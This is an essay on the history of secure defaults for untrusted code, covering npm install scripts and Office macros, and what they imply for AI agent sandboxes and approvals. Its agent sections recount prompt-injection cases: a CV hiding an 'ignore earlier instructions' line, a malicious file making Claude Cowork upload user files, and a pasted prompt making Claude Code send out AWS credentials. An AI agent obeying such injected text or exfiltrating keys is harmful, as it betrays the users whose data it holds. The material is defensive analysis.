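# How defaults for running untrusted code tightened, and what that implies for AI agent permissions

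## Untrusted code, defaults and AI agents

Untrusted code is software that a person runs without checking who wrote it or what it does. Most software developers run some every working day. They copy installation commands from websites, install packages that strangers maintain, start programs from ready-made images and add extensions to their browsers. Since 2025, many have also run AI agents on their own machines. These are programs that execute commands chosen by a language model. What any of this code is allowed to do depends largely on defaults, the settings that apply when the user hasn't chosen any. The defaults of older tools have had many years to change, and several became stricter after attacks. Agents are much newer, and their defaults are still changing.

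### Running code with a user's rights

An operating system gives permissions to users, and a program normally inherits the permissions of whoever starts it. A script that a developer has just downloaded can therefore open every file the developer can, including files it doesn't need.

The command-line tool for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, saves a developer's access keys as plain text in the file `.aws/credentials` in the home directory. Anyone with working keys can do whatever the developer can do in the cloud, which may include copying or deleting a customer database. AWS now advises against using long-lived keys for this purpose, though the tool also stores the short-lived replacements on disk. A malicious script run by the developer can read the file with one line of code and send it to an attacker's server with another. The script doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the operating system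 or ask for a password, because it runs with the developer's permissions.

Strangers' code reaches a computer by several routes. Many projects tell users to fetch a script from a web address and feed it straight into the shell, the program that runs typed commands, which executes the script before anyone has read it. A package registry is a public library of reusable code, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, and nearly anyone can upload to it. The tool that fetches a package also fetches everything the package depends on, and some packages contain install scripts, which run during installation. A container image is a bundle holding a program and all the files it needs. Starting a container from a stranger's image runs that program partly isolated from the rest of the machine, and the settings determine how isolated it is. A browser extension is a small program that adds functions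 to a web browser. An extension with permission to read every page can read webmail and bank statements, and its publisher can usually send it new code later.

In *npm hydra worm disclosure*, a warning sent to npm in 2016, Saccone argued that installing a package is as risky as pasting a web script into a shell, though people tend to see only the latter as reckless. With install scripts, Saccone wrote, "anything that you can do, the scripts can do". The warning's example was PhoneGap, a kit for building phone apps, which pulled in 463 other packages that 276 separate accounts could update. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) reports that an average npm package implicitly trusts 79 third-party packages, and that only 2.2% of packages declare install scripts. So for years npm let every package run install scripts even though few used them, a default that *npms defaults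 are bad* (2026) criticizes. In July 2026, npm stopped running install scripts unless the user allows them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced.

### Why the default matters more than the setting

A tool's default-setter is the company or project that decides its default, such as GitHub for npm, Google for the Chrome browser, and OpenAI for its coding agent Codex. When one tool is used much more than its rivals (the dominant tool), its default-setter in effect decides for most users of that kind of software. A hardening is a change that reduces what untrusted code or an agent can do unless someone allows more. An opt-in protection already exists but works only for those who switch it on. In 2016, for example, Saccone could recommend an npm option that skipped install scripts, but it didn't protect developers who had never heard of it.

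Many people leave default settings unchanged. *Influencing Software Usage*, a 1998 paper, cites a figure from the browser maker Netscape that 40% of visitors to its website were there because they had never changed their browser's home page. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, by Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), found that few projects turned on an optional security setting in Dependabot, GitHub's bot for proposing updates to the packages a project uses. The setting, introduced in July 2025, makes the bot wait before proposing a newly published version, so that others have time to find malware in it. Over the next ten months, 135 of 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot adopted the delay, or about 9%. Adoption was this low even though the projects, drawn from the 10,000 with the most stars on GitHub, were probably better maintained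 than most, and even though the last month of the study followed a widely reported attack on axios, a popular JavaScript package. Of 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from a tool that checks configuration files for risky settings.

In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day wait the default. This protected projects that had never touched the setting, and had a larger effect than the wait had produced in the ten months it had been optional.

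However, users do not always keep the defaults they are given. A waiting period barely affects them from day to day, but a tool that interrupts every few minutes to ask permission is distracting, and people find ways around it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written standing rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Tightening a default in a way that annoys people can leave many of them less protected than a milder default would have.

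*SoK* (Ruohonen, 2024), a review of 148 papers on secure defaults, traces the idea to a 1975 article by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Their rule of fail-safe defaults was to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so a program gets no access until someone grants it. Their rule of least privilege was that a program should have only the rights its job requires. They also wanted protection to be easy enough that people would apply it without thinking, and constant permission questions fail that requirement. Npm's old treatment of install scripts broke the first two rules for years, although both had already been published, so ignorance of them is a poor explanation for why defaults tightened slowly.

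### Four kinds of defence

**Asking the user** is the easiest defence to build, but it leaves the judgement to a person who is usually busy with something else. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and once per session swapped the text of a permission question for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier questions. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue. The exact percentages deserve more caution than the decline does, because the testers were working in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result when it was arguing for an alternative.

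**Checking provenance** means looking for evidence of who built or published a piece of software, and from what source. It can catch an attacker who uploads a malicious version with a stolen password, because the upload may lack the signed record that the project's usual build system creates. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) evaluated an optional rule in pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, that refuses any release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Only 17.5% of the attacked npm packages had any earlier evidence to compare against. Of 17 malicious releases that the rule flagged, 15 could have avoided detection if the attackers had added evidence. The rule also stopped 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages from installing, 14 of them because a maintainer had published one legitimate security fix by hand.

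**Limiting what code can reach** works without anyone judging whether the code is good. If a script cannot open the `.aws` folder, or cannot use the network, the theft described above fails whoever wrote the script. But legitimate programs need files and networks too, so every useful limit has exceptions, and attackers look for them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such a case. Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, ran inside a virtual machine that could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. Someone showed that a malicious file could give the agent an attacker's key to that service, and the agent then uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The network restriction worked as designed, but it allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic fixed the problem by rejecting any key but the machine's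 own.

**Delaying or scanning** code relies on somebody finding the malware before it reaches the user. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction of 12 attacks with stolen credentials, a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases. But the reconstruction includes only attacks that somebody noticed, and an attacker could write malware that stays inactive for a week. Waiting also holds back urgent fixes, so Dependabot exempts security updates from its delay.

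Tighter defaults often combine restrictions with user approval. For example, npm's new treatment of install scripts limits what a package can do at installation, then asks the user to approve exceptions.

### How an agent turns text into commands

A language model only produces text. An AI agent adds a program around the model, often called a harness, that acts on some of that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop OpenAI built for Codex. The harness assembles a prompt containing the user's request, a list of available tools, the rules on permissions, and the agent's current folder and shell. The model outputs either a final message or a tool call, such as a shell command that lists files. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times for a single request, until the model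 produces a final message.

The agent's commands are ordinary commands, so they run with the user's rights unless something restricts them. Anything the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a stranger's source file, enters the same stream of text as the user's instructions.

The second consequence makes prompt injection possible. A prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model may treat the hidden sentence as an instruction.

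Older software had a similar weakness that proved fixable. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and a vulnerable site runs them. Programmers can now pass the typed text to the database separately from the command, so the database never executes it. Operating systems can likewise mark a region of memory as data, which the processor will not run. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) draws this comparison and concludes that defences against prompt injection provide no such firm boundary. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C thinks the problem may never be completely fixed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the separation of instructions from data as an open research problem, "if attainable", and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026)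 finds that training models to rank instructions, or marking outside text as untrusted, lowers the risk without removing it.

The risk has become much lower in the best cases. In a July 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the testing firm Trajectory Labs, 72 attack scenarios, each tried ten times, never succeeded against three recent Claude models with Anthropic's added checks. They succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer on, and 19% of the time with no restrictions. But the attackers had tuned the scenarios on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models under test. Persistence also made a large difference on a different benchmark, where attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when attackers could adapt over a hundred tries.

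Sometimes the attacker's instructions come from the legitimate user, so there is no foreign text to detect. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague by email to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt's ordinary-looking setup steps included a request to read the `.aws/credentials` file, encode its contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A malicious script would commit the same theft, but this attacker wrote the instructions in English. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped it.

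Agent add-ons, the skills, plugins and tool servers that give an agent new abilities, pose both dangers. An add-on may contain malicious code, which reviewers can look for in the usual ways. An add-on without malicious code can still deliver harmful instructions to the agent, as when a tool that has passed malware checks fetches a stranger's project description with instructions hidden in it.

### The controls on agents, and the question they raise

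Four controls come up constantly in discussions of agents:

- A sandbox is a technical boundary on the files, network and processes that a program can reach.
- An approval prompt is a question asking the user to allow one action before it runs.
- In classifier review, a model checks each action of an agent and allows or blocks it in place of the user.
- Full-access mode is a setting in which an agent acts with all the user's rights and no checks.

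A product's full-access mode can still have exceptions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists a few actions, such as deleting critical folders, that Claude Code will not approve automatically even in its nearest equivalent to full access.

A sandbox and an approval prompt do different jobs, and agents often use them together. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes how the sandbox limits what Codex can do on its own, while the approval policy determines when it must ask to go further. By default, Codex can write only in the current project's folder and its commands have no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Claude Code's sandbox is off unless users switch it on, and since August 2026 its default for most individual and team subscribers has been classifier review. Because two of the leading coding agents start from different kinds of defence, a forecast that agents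 will become "more restricted" could come true for one and mean very little for the other.

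## How to date a change of default

Changes of default in older tools are similarly hard to date. Microsoft Office documents can contain macros, small programs that automate routine work and that attackers have used since the 1990s to spread malware. Word started blocking macros from strangers by default in either 1999 or 2022, depending on what counts as blocking. Anyone measuring how long defaults take to tighten has to settle such questions first.

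### Forecasting from similar cases

The measurements are for what is now called reference-class forecasting, a method that goes back to Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). They distinguished what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from what the forecaster knows about similar cases, and argued that people rely on the first kind of knowledge even when they have little of it. Someone planning a building thinks about deliveries, strikes and weather, finds each delay unlikely, and overlooks how likely it is that at least one will happen. The planner can make a more reasonable estimate by asking how long similar buildings took, without having to foresee the particular delay.

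Their procedure has five steps, which they illustrate with a publisher predicting the sales of a book. The publisher chooses a class of similar books and finds that they sell 4,000 copies on average. Having read the manuscript, the publisher guesses 12,000. The next step is to estimate how good such guesses are. A publisher who can tell which of two manuscripts will sell more 80% of the time scores 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last step moves the guess towards the average by that amount:

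4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

If the publisher's guesses were no better than chance, the forecast would simply be 4,000.

Kahneman and Tversky also warned that when people give a range they are 98% sure of, the true value typically falls outside it more than a quarter of the time. Knowing the details of a case narrows the range less than most people expect. If predictions correlate with outcomes at 0.4, the right range for a single case is only 8% narrower than the range for the whole class.

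The hard part is choosing the reference class, because a broader class has more cases but they are less alike. One of Kahneman and Tversky's suggestions was to change the quantity being compared. For example, the percentages by which two unrelated engineering projects ran over budget are easier to compare than their costs. For defaults, we can compare lags in years. Word and npm are very different software, but for both we can ask how long users waited for protection after the first serious attack. Kahneman and Tversky were suggesting better practice, and nobody had yet tested their advice systematically.

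### The six dates

For each kind of untrusted code, six dates turn the history into data:

1. The first authoritative warning, when a security agency, the default-setter or a researcher publicly describes the danger.
2. The first serious attack.
3. The first opt-in protection of the kind that later becomes the default.
4. The first rival tool with a protective default.
5. The protective default in the dominant tool.
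6. The point at which users can no longer easily switch the protection off.

The warning lag is the time from the first authoritative warning to the protective default in the dominant tool. The incident lag is the time from the first serious attack to that same default. The remaining dates help explain a long lag. If an opt-in protection existed for years, whoever set the default had a working defence and chose not to turn it on by default. If a rival had already made such a defence its default, doing so was practical for at least some users.

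### Rules for the hard choices

An attack is serious if it harmed people who had not agreed to a test and someone other than the attacker documented the harm. Harm means theft, lost data or interrupted work. These criteria exclude demonstrations and malicious code that spreads widely but does nothing else. Excluding such code is debatable, because a harmless outbreak shows that a harmful one is possible. If an outbreak fails only on this point, it is worth doing a second calculation that counts it as serious.

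The date of a change is the day whoever sets the default starts shipping it to ordinary users, not the day it is announced or released in preview. Many changes are partial. A default counts as protective only if the warning itself offers no way to let the code run, so a dialogue box with an "Enable" button is a partial change, however alarming its text. If a change covers only some products or operating systems, the date is when it reached the ones most people use, with a note on the rest.

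If a default was tightened, loosened and then tightened again, the date of the change is the start of the current unbroken tight period. An earlier tight period that lasted a year or more gets a separate lag, because a forecast may concern either the time until a default first tightens or the time until it stays tight.

If the dominant tool has not yet changed its default, the entry is "more than *x* years so far". Leaving these cases out would make defaults seem to change faster than they do, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be unfinished. For example, the correct entry for Office macros in January 2022 was "more than 22 years".

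The remaining danger is hindsight, because someone who knows when a default changed will tend to look for a cause shortly before it and so find a short lag. It helps to write down the definition of a serious attack first, take the earliest event that meets it rather than the most famous, and then repeat the calculation with the other plausible candidates.

### Office macros from Concept to the 2022 block

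Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) dates the first macro virus to 1994, when the researcher Joel McNamara wrote one as a demonstration and kept it secret. In 1995 an unknown author released another, Concept. By late 1997 it reportedly accounted for half of all virus infections, but besides spreading it only showed an odd dialogue box. Ducklin recalls in *That didn’t last!* (2022) that Microsoft called it a "prank macro". Under the rule above, Concept was not a serious attack.

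The Melissa virus arrived in a Word document and emailed itself to the first 50 people in the victim's address book. According to CERT/CC (1999), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to security incidents, the first confirmed reports came on Friday 26 March 1999, and by Monday the virus had reached more than 100,000 computers. Some organisations had to take their mail systems offline, and one received 32,000 copies within 45 minutes. The centre issued its advisory, *Melissa Macro Virus* (1999), on 27 March, and later told users to disable macros by default. The US Department of Energy's incident team had counted over 1,000 macro virus variants by 1998, so an earlier authoritative warning probably exists.

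Melissa spread even though Word already prompted users before running macros, because too many of them chose to enable the macros. In a statement of 30 March, Microsoft (1999) pointed out that Word showed this prompt by default and advised users to respond by disabling macros they weren't sure about.

Word 2000 had a stricter default, installing with its security level set to "High", according to Wyatt's *Disabled Macros*. At that level, Word disabled all unsigned macros without notifying the user, according to Microsoft's *Using Signed Office VBA Projects*. Excel defaulted to the more lenient medium security, according to CERT/CC's *MS Excel XLM Text Macro execution fails to trigger warning* (2002). At that level, Excel asked the user whether to enable macros.

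Then Microsoft loosened the default again. Microsoft's *Evaluate default security settings and privacy options for the 2007 Office system* explains that earlier versions gave users no option to enable unsigned macros, whereas Office 2007 notified users and let them enable the macros. The 2007 warning bar at least led to a dialogue box that described the risk. Office 2010 replaced it with a bar whose one obvious button was "Enable Content". In *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros?*, the security analyst Dormann (2016) called that a step backwards. Users could still see an explanation of the risk, but only by clicking on the words "Macros have been disabled", which Dormann discovered only while finishing the article.

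Macro viruses had meanwhile nearly died out and come back. CIO's *Microsoft adds macros lockdown feature in Office 2016* says they declined because Microsoft disabled macros by default, and puts the comeback in the two years before 2016. Check Point Research instead says they declined because criminals had started to work for profit, and macros seemed useless for stealing card details. The criminals returned once they realised that a macro need only download another program, and that many users would click the button if a document asked them to. Both accounts may be partly right, so the decline is weak evidence of how well Word 2000's default worked.

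*New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* (2016) describes an opt-in protection that Microsoft introduced on 22 March 2016. It let administrators block macros in files from the internet, and users had no button to override the block. Microsoft reported at the time that 98% of the threats aimed at Office in its business email service used macros. Dormann's article followed on 8 June, and CISA's *Increased Risks from Macro-Based Malware* (2016) passed on the warning a day later, but the default didn't change for six more years.

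Microsoft announced on 7 February 2022 that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. Office identifies these files by the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to files from browsers and email. It blocks macros in a labelled file unless the file is in a trusted folder, a trusted publisher has signed the macros, an administrator's policy allows them, or the user had already enabled them in that file before the change. The new warning has only a "Learn More" button, so to run the macros anyway, the user has to open the file's properties in Windows and tick "Unblock".

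A preview version got the change on 12 April, and ordinary subscribers began to get it later. On 7 July Microsoft (2022) withdrew it from them, citing feedback. Ducklin's *Office macro security* attributes the complaints largely to organisations that shared documents through cloud servers, which Office treated as the internet. On 20 July Microsoft announced that it would resume the rollout. It had rewritten its instructions for users and administrators but announced no weakening of the block. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* gives 27 July 2022 as the start of the rollout to its Current Channel, the version ordinary subscribers get. The slowest business channel followed in January 2023, and the planning program Project in August 2024. The change doesn't cover Office on Macs, phones or the web.

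| Date to record | Office macros |
|---|---|
| First authoritative warning | 27 March 1999 at the latest |
| First serious attack | 26 March 1999 (Melissa) |
| First opt-in protection | 22 March 2016 |
| First rival with a protective default | Not established |
| Protective default in the dominant tool | 27 July 2022 |
| Users can no longer easily switch it off | Not reached; they can still unblock single files |

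The incident lag is 23 years and 4 months, and the warning lag is at least that long. The July reversal moved the end date by a few weeks at most.

### How attackers responded

Attackers changed their methods before the block was fully rolled out. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* compares email campaigns the security firm tracked in October 2021 and June 2022. The use of macro attachments fell by about 66%, while campaigns using Windows shortcuts or container files, such as disk images and compressed archives, rose by nearly 175%. Campaigns with shortcut files rose by 1,675%, probably from a very small starting number. Containers helped attackers because Windows put the Mark of the Web on the container and not on the document inside.

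This period ended a month before the lasting rollout, so attackers must have been reacting largely to Microsoft's announcements. The first of these, in October 2021, concerned an older type of Excel macro. Proofpoint counted campaigns, not victims, and a single busy group could distort the monthly figures. Later measurements are consistent with Proofpoint's, however. IBM X-Force saw 93% less spam carrying documents with macros in 2023 than a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2022, archives delivered 44% of the malware that HP's security division detected and Office files 32%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Use Archive Files and HTML Smuggling to Bypass Detection Tools*. The new default made macros much less useful to attackers, who switched to other methods. A fall in one type of attack is therefore a poor guide to when a default changed, and the harm doesn't end when the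 default is tightened.

### How the choice of first attack changes the answer

Melissa is the first attack that meets the definition, but there are arguments for two other starting points. Concept showed four years earlier that macros could spread from computer to computer. Around 2014, professional criminals revived macro attacks, exploiting a default weaker than the one in Word 2000.

| Starting point | Lag to Word 2000's default (1999) | Lag to the block of July 2022 |
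|---|---|---|
| Concept, late 1995 | 3 to 4 years | Almost 27 years |
| Melissa, March 1999 | Less than a year | 23 years 4 months |
| Return of macro malware, about 2014 | Does not apply | About 8 years |

The 8-year figure is best kept as a second estimate beside the 23 years. It fits a tidy story in which criminals return, experts warn and Microsoft acts, but counting from the revival means assuming that Microsoft learned nothing about macros from the attacks of the 1990s. The revival also stands out as a starting point mainly to someone who knows what happened in 2022.

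The end point matters even more than the starting point. In 2005, a careful researcher would have recorded that Word's default became protective within a year of Melissa, and classed Office as a quick success. That was correct at the time, but Microsoft undid the change two years later.

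## Package registries and install scripts

npm's treatment of install scripts is a simpler case than Office macros, because its default changed only once. For sixteen years, by the count of blog.stephane-robert.info, npm ran the install scripts of every package it fetched. In 2016 security researchers publicly described a worm that could exploit this. One arrived in September 2025, and npm changed the default ten months later.

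### How one package reaches many machines

Each npm package contains a file, `package.json`, that lists the other packages it needs. It also holds the package's install scripts, if there are any, as commands under names such as `preinstall` and `postinstall`. An attack through such a command goes like this:

1. The attacker gets into a maintainer's npm account, often with a fake login page, and publishes a new version of the maintainer's package with a malicious `postinstall` command.
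2. Other projects depend on that package. Unless they have fixed an exact version, they accept small updates automatically, and their next installation fetches the new one.
3. npm runs the command with the rights of whoever typed `npm install`.
4. The command searches the machine for passwords and keys and sends them to the attacker.

The victim doesn't have to use the package, or even know about it, since it may be a dependency of a dependency. Build servers also install packages, and these servers often hold the keys for releasing a company's software.

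A malicious script can steal a publishing token, a long string that npm accepts instead of a password so that a program can publish packages without a person present. The script can then look up which packages the token's owner maintains, copy itself into each of them and publish new versions. Anyone who installs one of those versions runs the script too, and if they also have a token, the cycle repeats. A program that spreads by itself in this way is called a worm.

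A worm spreads if each infected publisher infects, on average, more than one other. That average is roughly *n* × *m* × *p*, where *n* is the number of packages a publisher controls, *m* is the number of other publishers who install each infected version before someone removes it, and *p* is the chance that the code runs on such a publisher's machine and finds a usable token. As an invented example, suppose a publisher has five packages, two other publishers install each one, and *p* is 30%. Each infected publisher then infects 5 × 2 × 0.3 = 3 more, and the worm spreads. If *p* falls to 5%, the average is 0.5 and the worm dies out. Blocking install scripts or removing tokens lowers *p*, and a waiting period lowers *m*.

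### npm's answer to the 2016 warning

Saccone reported the danger to npm on 4 January 2016, with a working demonstration. Four days later npm confirmed that install scripts worked as intended and that it had no plans to change them. The CERT Coordination Center, which had also issued the Melissa advisory, warned the public on 26 March in *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* (2016). It blamed a combination of features: projects accepted new versions automatically, publishers stayed logged in indefinitely, and nearly everyone used the same registry. In its example, an attacker persuades one publisher to install a package containing a worm. The worm creates a new package with an install script, makes all of the publisher's other packages depend on it, and publishes them as bug fixes.

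The centre knew of no practical solution. It suggested that publishers log out when they weren't publishing, and that users lock their dependency versions or install with the `--ignore-scripts` option.

npm's statement to the centre described install scripts as "intrinsic to the operation of npm". Anything short of disabling them, the company argued, would mean predicting what a stranger's script will do, and no program can do that reliably for every script. It planned to rely on its control of the registry instead. If a worm appeared, npm could halt all publishing at once and return infected packages to their last good versions. The reasoning in npm's *Package install scripts vulnerability*, a blog post from the same time, was that the usefulness of the scripts outweighed the risk of worms, though the company promised to keep the question under review.

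npm could have asked users to approve scripts package by package, an option the argument about prediction left out. This requires no prediction and is how npm works now. In 2016 it would probably have bothered many more people, because more packages compiled code during installation. The blog post also noted that a developer who installs a malicious package and then uses it will run the malicious code anyway, which is still true.

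### eslint-scope and the rejected proposal

In July 2018 someone published a malicious version of eslint-scope, a component of the code checker ESLint with 59 million downloads. Its install script fetched more code from Pastebin, a site for sharing text, and ran it. Because of a bug, the script ran the code as soon as the first piece arrived, without waiting for the rest. This caused errors that people quickly reported, which exposed the attack.

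jamie.build's *How to build an npm worm*, written the same day, describes the script as a worm that failed to spread because of this bug. That was partly a guess, since the code on Pastebin had already disappeared and the script itself did nothing but fetch it. But npm responded by revoking every publishing token, which forced all publishers to log in again. The interruption to their work makes this a serious attack under the definition above, whether or not it was a worm. Smaller attacks before it may qualify too, so July 2018 is the latest possible date for the first one.

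Since the warning, npm had added optional two-factor login, files that lock dependency versions, and tools for auditing packages, but it hadn't changed install scripts. The critic writing on jamie.build suspected that the company, then a start-up with investors to satisfy, was avoiding anything that made publishing harder. That is a guess about motives, though npm had itself given convenience as the reason in 2016.

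npm kept running install scripts by default after GitHub bought it in 2020. A formal proposal in 2021 to make them opt-in received 369 approving reactions, but npm's maintainers rejected it as too disruptive, according to JamieMagee (2026), in *[RFC] Make install scripts opt-in*, the later proposal that eventually succeeded.

### Rival tools change first

Some other tools that install packages from npm's registry restricted install scripts earlier. Deno runs an npm package's install scripts only if the user approves them, and since mid-2024 it has had an option for naming the approved packages. Bun also blocks the scripts, except those of packages on a built-in list of well-known ones. pnpm ran them for years but stopped in version 10, released in January 2025.

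JamieMagee counts the rewritten version of Yarn, released in 2020, among the tools that block install scripts. But blocking appears to have been a setting that projects had to turn on themselves rather than the default.

The maintainers of these tools had an easier decision than npm's did. People choose Bun or pnpm deliberately and can go back to npm if a package breaks. npm comes with Node.js, the program most developers use to run JavaScript outside a browser, so its users include everyone who never chose a package manager, and a change that broke packages would have affected them all.

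Among major JavaScript package managers, npm was the only one left that ran dependencies' install scripts by default. JamieMagee made this claim about all major package managers, but tools for other languages also run packages' code. Python's pip can still run a package's own build code during installation when no ready-built version is available, about 14 years after a 2012 complaint requesting that it stop executing arbitrary code from the internet. Cargo, the tool for the Rust language, runs dependencies' build scripts with no sandbox, and a request for one has been open since July 2018. PHP's Composer tightened its defaults much sooner than npm, requiring approval for plugins from December 2021.

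### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Two large attacks hit npm in September 2025, a week apart, and later accounts sometimes confuse how they worked.

On 8 September, attackers published malicious versions of 18 packages after tricking a maintainer into giving up a login. The packages included chalk and debug, each with more than 300 million weekly downloads. JamieMagee's proposal lists this among the attacks that came through `postinstall`, apparently by mistake. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the attackers put their code in the packages' `index.js` files, which run when a program uses the package. Krebs on Security (2025) and Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk* describe code that ran in web browsers, where it watched for cryptocurrency payments and redirected them to the attackers. Install scripts run on the developer's machine,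 so they would have been the wrong place for code that targeted visitors to websites built with the packages. Blocking install scripts would therefore not have stopped this attack.

The Shai-Hulud worm, which the security firm Socket disclosed on 15 September, depended on install scripts. The CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) describes how a `postinstall` command ran `bundle.js`, which downloaded TruffleHog, a legitimate tool for finding passwords and keys left in files. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) adds that the worm looked for GitHub tokens and for keys for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services. It posted what it found in a public GitHub repository named after itself. Then it logged in to npm as the victim, inserted its code into the victim's other packages and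 published them.

Shai-Hulud closely resembled the worm described in the 2016 warning. The main difference was that Shai-Hulud altered existing packages, while the hypothetical worm made them depend on a new one. Shai-Hulud infected over 500 packages, including some from the security company CrowdStrike. npm's plan in 2016 was to detect and stop a worm quickly, but that plan didn't prevent a large outbreak.

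In late March 2026, an attacker took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, which has about 83 million weekly downloads. The attacker published versions of axios that contained no malicious code themselves but listed a new dependency, plain-crypto-js. Axios never used this package, which existed only to run a `postinstall` script that installed a remote-control program. To make plain-crypto-js look established, the attacker had published a harmless version 18 hours before the malicious one. npm removed the compromised axios versions after two to three hours. There were further waves of Shai-Hulud in 2026, and TrustedSec's *Shai-Hulud Is Back, and This Time It Ate the Whole Ecosystem* found that they still started from `preinstall` or `postinstall`.

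### Eight weeks from proposal to release

GitHub first responded to Shai-Hulud by tightening the rules for publishing, and left installation unchanged for months. In February 2026 it added an option to refuse dependencies that come straight from a Git repository, because such a dependency could run code even when the user had disabled install scripts. GitHub recommended the strict setting to everyone, but its *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains that the option was permissive by default for backward compatibility.

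After the axios incident, JamieMagee submitted the new proposal on 14 May 2026, and npm's maintainers accepted it on 8 June. GitHub (2026) announced the change for the next major version and added warnings about it to npm 11.16.0. npm 12, released on 8 July, blocks install scripts, Git dependencies and dependencies from other web addresses unless the user allows them.

| Date to record | npm install scripts |
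|---|---|
| First authoritative warning | 26 March 2016 |
| First serious attack | July 2018 at the latest (eslint-scope) |
| First opt-in protection | March 2016 at the latest (`--ignore-scripts`) |
| First rival with a protective default | Mid-2024 at the latest (Deno) |
| Protective default in the dominant tool | 8 July 2026 |
| Users can no longer easily switch it off | Not reached; one option allows every script |

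The warning lag is 10 years and 3 months, and the incident lag is 8 years. npm changed its default 18 months after pnpm, just under 10 months after the Shai-Hulud attack, a little over 3 months after the axios attack, and 55 days after the successful proposal.

The shorter intervals show that GitHub responded quickly once it had decided to act, but a forecaster in 2018 could not have known that the attack that mattered was still seven years away. The ten months help answer the narrower question of how long a company takes to change a default after a very large attack, when rivals have already shown that the change works. The cause of the change is still uncertain. GitHub kept the old default for six months after Shai-Hulud and proposed nothing until after the axios attack, so the second attack may have been needed, or the preparations may have taken that long.

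The end date is also debatable. On 8 July, npm 12 became the version people get when they update npm, but many never update it separately and use the copy bundled with Node.js. In *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (2026), Gooding, who writes for Socket, reported that the npm team hoped to add npm 12 to Node 24 and Node 26, but that the Node release team would decide. If it isn't added, users who rely on the bundled copy would have to wait for Node 27. Under the rule that a change counts when it reaches the products most people use, the end date could be later than July.

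npm 12's new default seems strict enough to count as protective, even though the warning it prints when it skips a script includes the command for approving that script. Word's old warning similarly included an "Enable Content" button. But npm finishes the installation without the script, and a user who wants to run it has to type a separate command.

### Why the change had become cheap

The objection in 2021 was that blocking install scripts by default would be disruptive, but by 2026 fewer packages depended on them. Install scripts had mostly served packages containing code in languages such as C++, which has to be compiled for each type of computer. Many popular packages, including esbuild and SWC, had since switched to publishing ready-compiled versions and letting npm pick the right one. leobalter, a participant in the discussion of the proposal, described the packages that still needed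 scripts as a small but legitimate remainder. pnpm's users had also been working without automatic scripts since January 2025, which gave maintainers of popular packages an earlier reason to deal with the problem.

npm 12's design further reduced the work of blocking install scripts. `--ignore-scripts` blocks every package's scripts, so a project with one package that needs a script can't use it without extra work. npm 12 instead keeps an allowlist of approved packages in `package.json`, which a team sets up once and shares. Users could build the list before anything broke, because npm 11.16.0 ran scripts as before and only reported which ones lacked approval.

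npm 12 also skips unapproved scripts without failing the installation, unless the user chooses a stricter setting meant for build servers. This avoids breaking installations that would have worked anyway, but it can postpone the trouble. If a package needed its script to compile something, the program fails later, when it tries to load the missing part. Packages such as bcrypt, and tools that download a browser, such as Puppeteer and Playwright, still need approval. GitHub also withdrew an unrelated change that would have made npm 12 stop with an error whenever it found an unknown setting in a configuration file. Gooding points out that this sort of friction is what stalls security upgrades.

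Some participants in the discussion thought the proposal was too weak. One of them, brunoborges, asked why npm should keep install scripts at all, since people will be tempted to use them carelessly as long as they are available. leobalter replied that removing them would break the packages that still need them and leave those packages no clean alternative, and that later versions could tighten an allowlist.

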